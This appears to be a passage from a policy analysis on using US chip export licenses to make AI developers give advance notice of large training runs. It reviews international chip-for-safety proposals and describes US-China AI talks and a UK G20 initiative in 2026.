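In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to serve its models abroad, and BIS grants it a license on condition that it report its planned training runs every quarter, using the dates and threshold in BIS's 2024 proposal. The developer plans to start a two-month run on 50,000 H100s in Texas on August 1. The timetable after April is invented and fairly generous.

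| Date | Step | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| April 15 | The developer reports the run to BIS | It decides on the run in late April and first reports it in July |
| May 15 | BIS receives answers to its questions and checks them | BIS has no independent view of the chips in Texas and misses an omission |
| June 1 | The Commerce Secretary decides whether to share the notice | The developer or the Pentagon objects, and the Secretary refuses |
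| June 30 | Washington sends the notice to Beijing | The president holds it back during a trade dispute |
| July 10 | Chinese officials assess it | They suspect that it hides a larger run |
| July 15 | Beijing sends its own notice | A Chinese developer has left out a run on smuggled chips |

If the first five steps each worked 90 percent of the time, independently of one another, Beijing would receive and believe a correct notice for:

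0.9^5 ≈ 59 percent of runs

The real steps wouldn't be independent. All of them might work in a calm year, but in a crisis the Secretary, the president and the Chinese officials could all lose confidence in the same week, and the system would then fail when both governments most needed it.

If the developer decided on the August run late and first reported it on July 15, and the later steps took as long as before, Washington would send the notice on September 29, two days before the run ended. A duty to report within a week of deciding on a run, with a fixed deadline for forwarding the report, would easily fix this delay. A statute could also remove the Secretary's discretion, as Congress did with chemical weapons. Neither change would help BIS find a run the developer had concealed.

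### Proposals that trade chips for safety rules

Two proposals from 2024 would instead use access to chips to bind states, and each state would then have to bind its own developers.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes an agreement whose members would commit to regulating advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits with other countries, and keeping outsiders from undercutting the agreement, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. An international body would set standards, and members would write them into their own laws. Inspectors and other members would check compliance. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership and therefore its access to advanced chips.

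This arrangement resembles the full-scope safeguards that nuclear suppliers demand. O'Keefe admits the comparison is imperfect because AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. He also thinks the plan works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government might regulate its leading companies leniently, and American officials already have reason to do so.

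*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a similar trade in more detail. Developers would first have to notify their own government before large training runs. An international agency would then set common standards and monitor them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any state that the agency hadn't found compliant.

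The agreement would develop in stages:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and manufacturers, sellers and resellers report transfers to a registry.
2. Auditors check the chain of custody at random, and the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip.
3. New chips include security features, such as a way to verify their location.
4. Members withhold chips from states that stay outside the system.

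Belfield suggests that the registry could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. He also proposes that governments let their own developers accumulate large numbers of chips only if they comply with the rules. This would cover the developer in Texas, which an export license can't. But it would be a domestic license, and ECRA gives BIS no general power to require one.

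Neither proposal solves the problem of reassuring China. O'Keefe leaves Chinese membership open and warns that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the plan unless China joined. Belfield expects China to stay out because of general hostility, its objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. He argues that his agreement would at least let China regain access to chips by accepting verified rules.

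Offering China chips in return for cooperation on AI rules looked more promising in 2024 than it does now. Belfield assumed that bipartisan support would keep the export controls in place for the foreseeable future. The US has since licensed H200 chips for sale to China without asking for any such rules, and the Chinese government has kept most of them out of the mainland, so chips now look like a weak incentive for China to cooperate.

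License conditions may work better on countries that have no chip industry. The Carnegie Endowment recommended in 2025 that Washington use chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". Such deals could bring more data centers under common rules, which might make an eventual agreement with China easier to monitor.

Research on verifying AI treaties gives export controls a supporting role. Scher and Thiergart note that the controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so a verification system needs fewer governments to take part. They also suggest that strong controls and secure model weights might make an international agreement unnecessary for a while, because the United States could then govern the most advanced AI through domestic law. They assume that governments are heavily involved in AI development, so they say little about how to get information from a private company.

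Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three include export controls on AI chips, five include reports on how computing power is used, and only two include both. They describe export controls as a way to keep new chips under supervision. Their comparison has no category for using a license to obtain a developer's reports, which suggests the idea has received little attention in this field.

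### What governments discussed in 2026

In 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed exchanging AI warnings. Chinese state media and commentators were skeptical before the talks began. Asia Times (2026) reported that they attributed American interest to fear of falling behind and expected Washington to tighten its controls further.

On September 20, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out chip export controls. This kept the alert system out of the most bitter dispute, but neither side could offer changes to the controls in exchange for better information.

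Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, though the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Both describe the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

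In November, Bessent said the US and China expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The alert channel comes closest to the disclosures a license might support, but its terms lack detail. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The statements also don't explain how the US government would learn of an incident inside a private company. Anthropic's promise to report serious jailbreaks and misuse might produce some warnings. For most other incidents, the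 government would apparently depend on voluntary disclosure by the developer or on state laws such as California's.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Beijing went ahead with the agreement even though the United States had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting, which is some evidence that the controls don't rule out cooperation on safety. But the two governments agreed only on broad aims, and neither is publicly known to have asked the other for advance notice of training runs.

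On November 30, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement on AI, a "Manchester Compact." Its subjects would include human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Incident disclosure would overlap with the US-China channel, and independent checks could give other governments more reason to believe what they are told. The announced subjects don't include advance notice of training runs. As G20 members, the United States and China would each have to decide whether to accept the compact and how to make their own companies supply the information.
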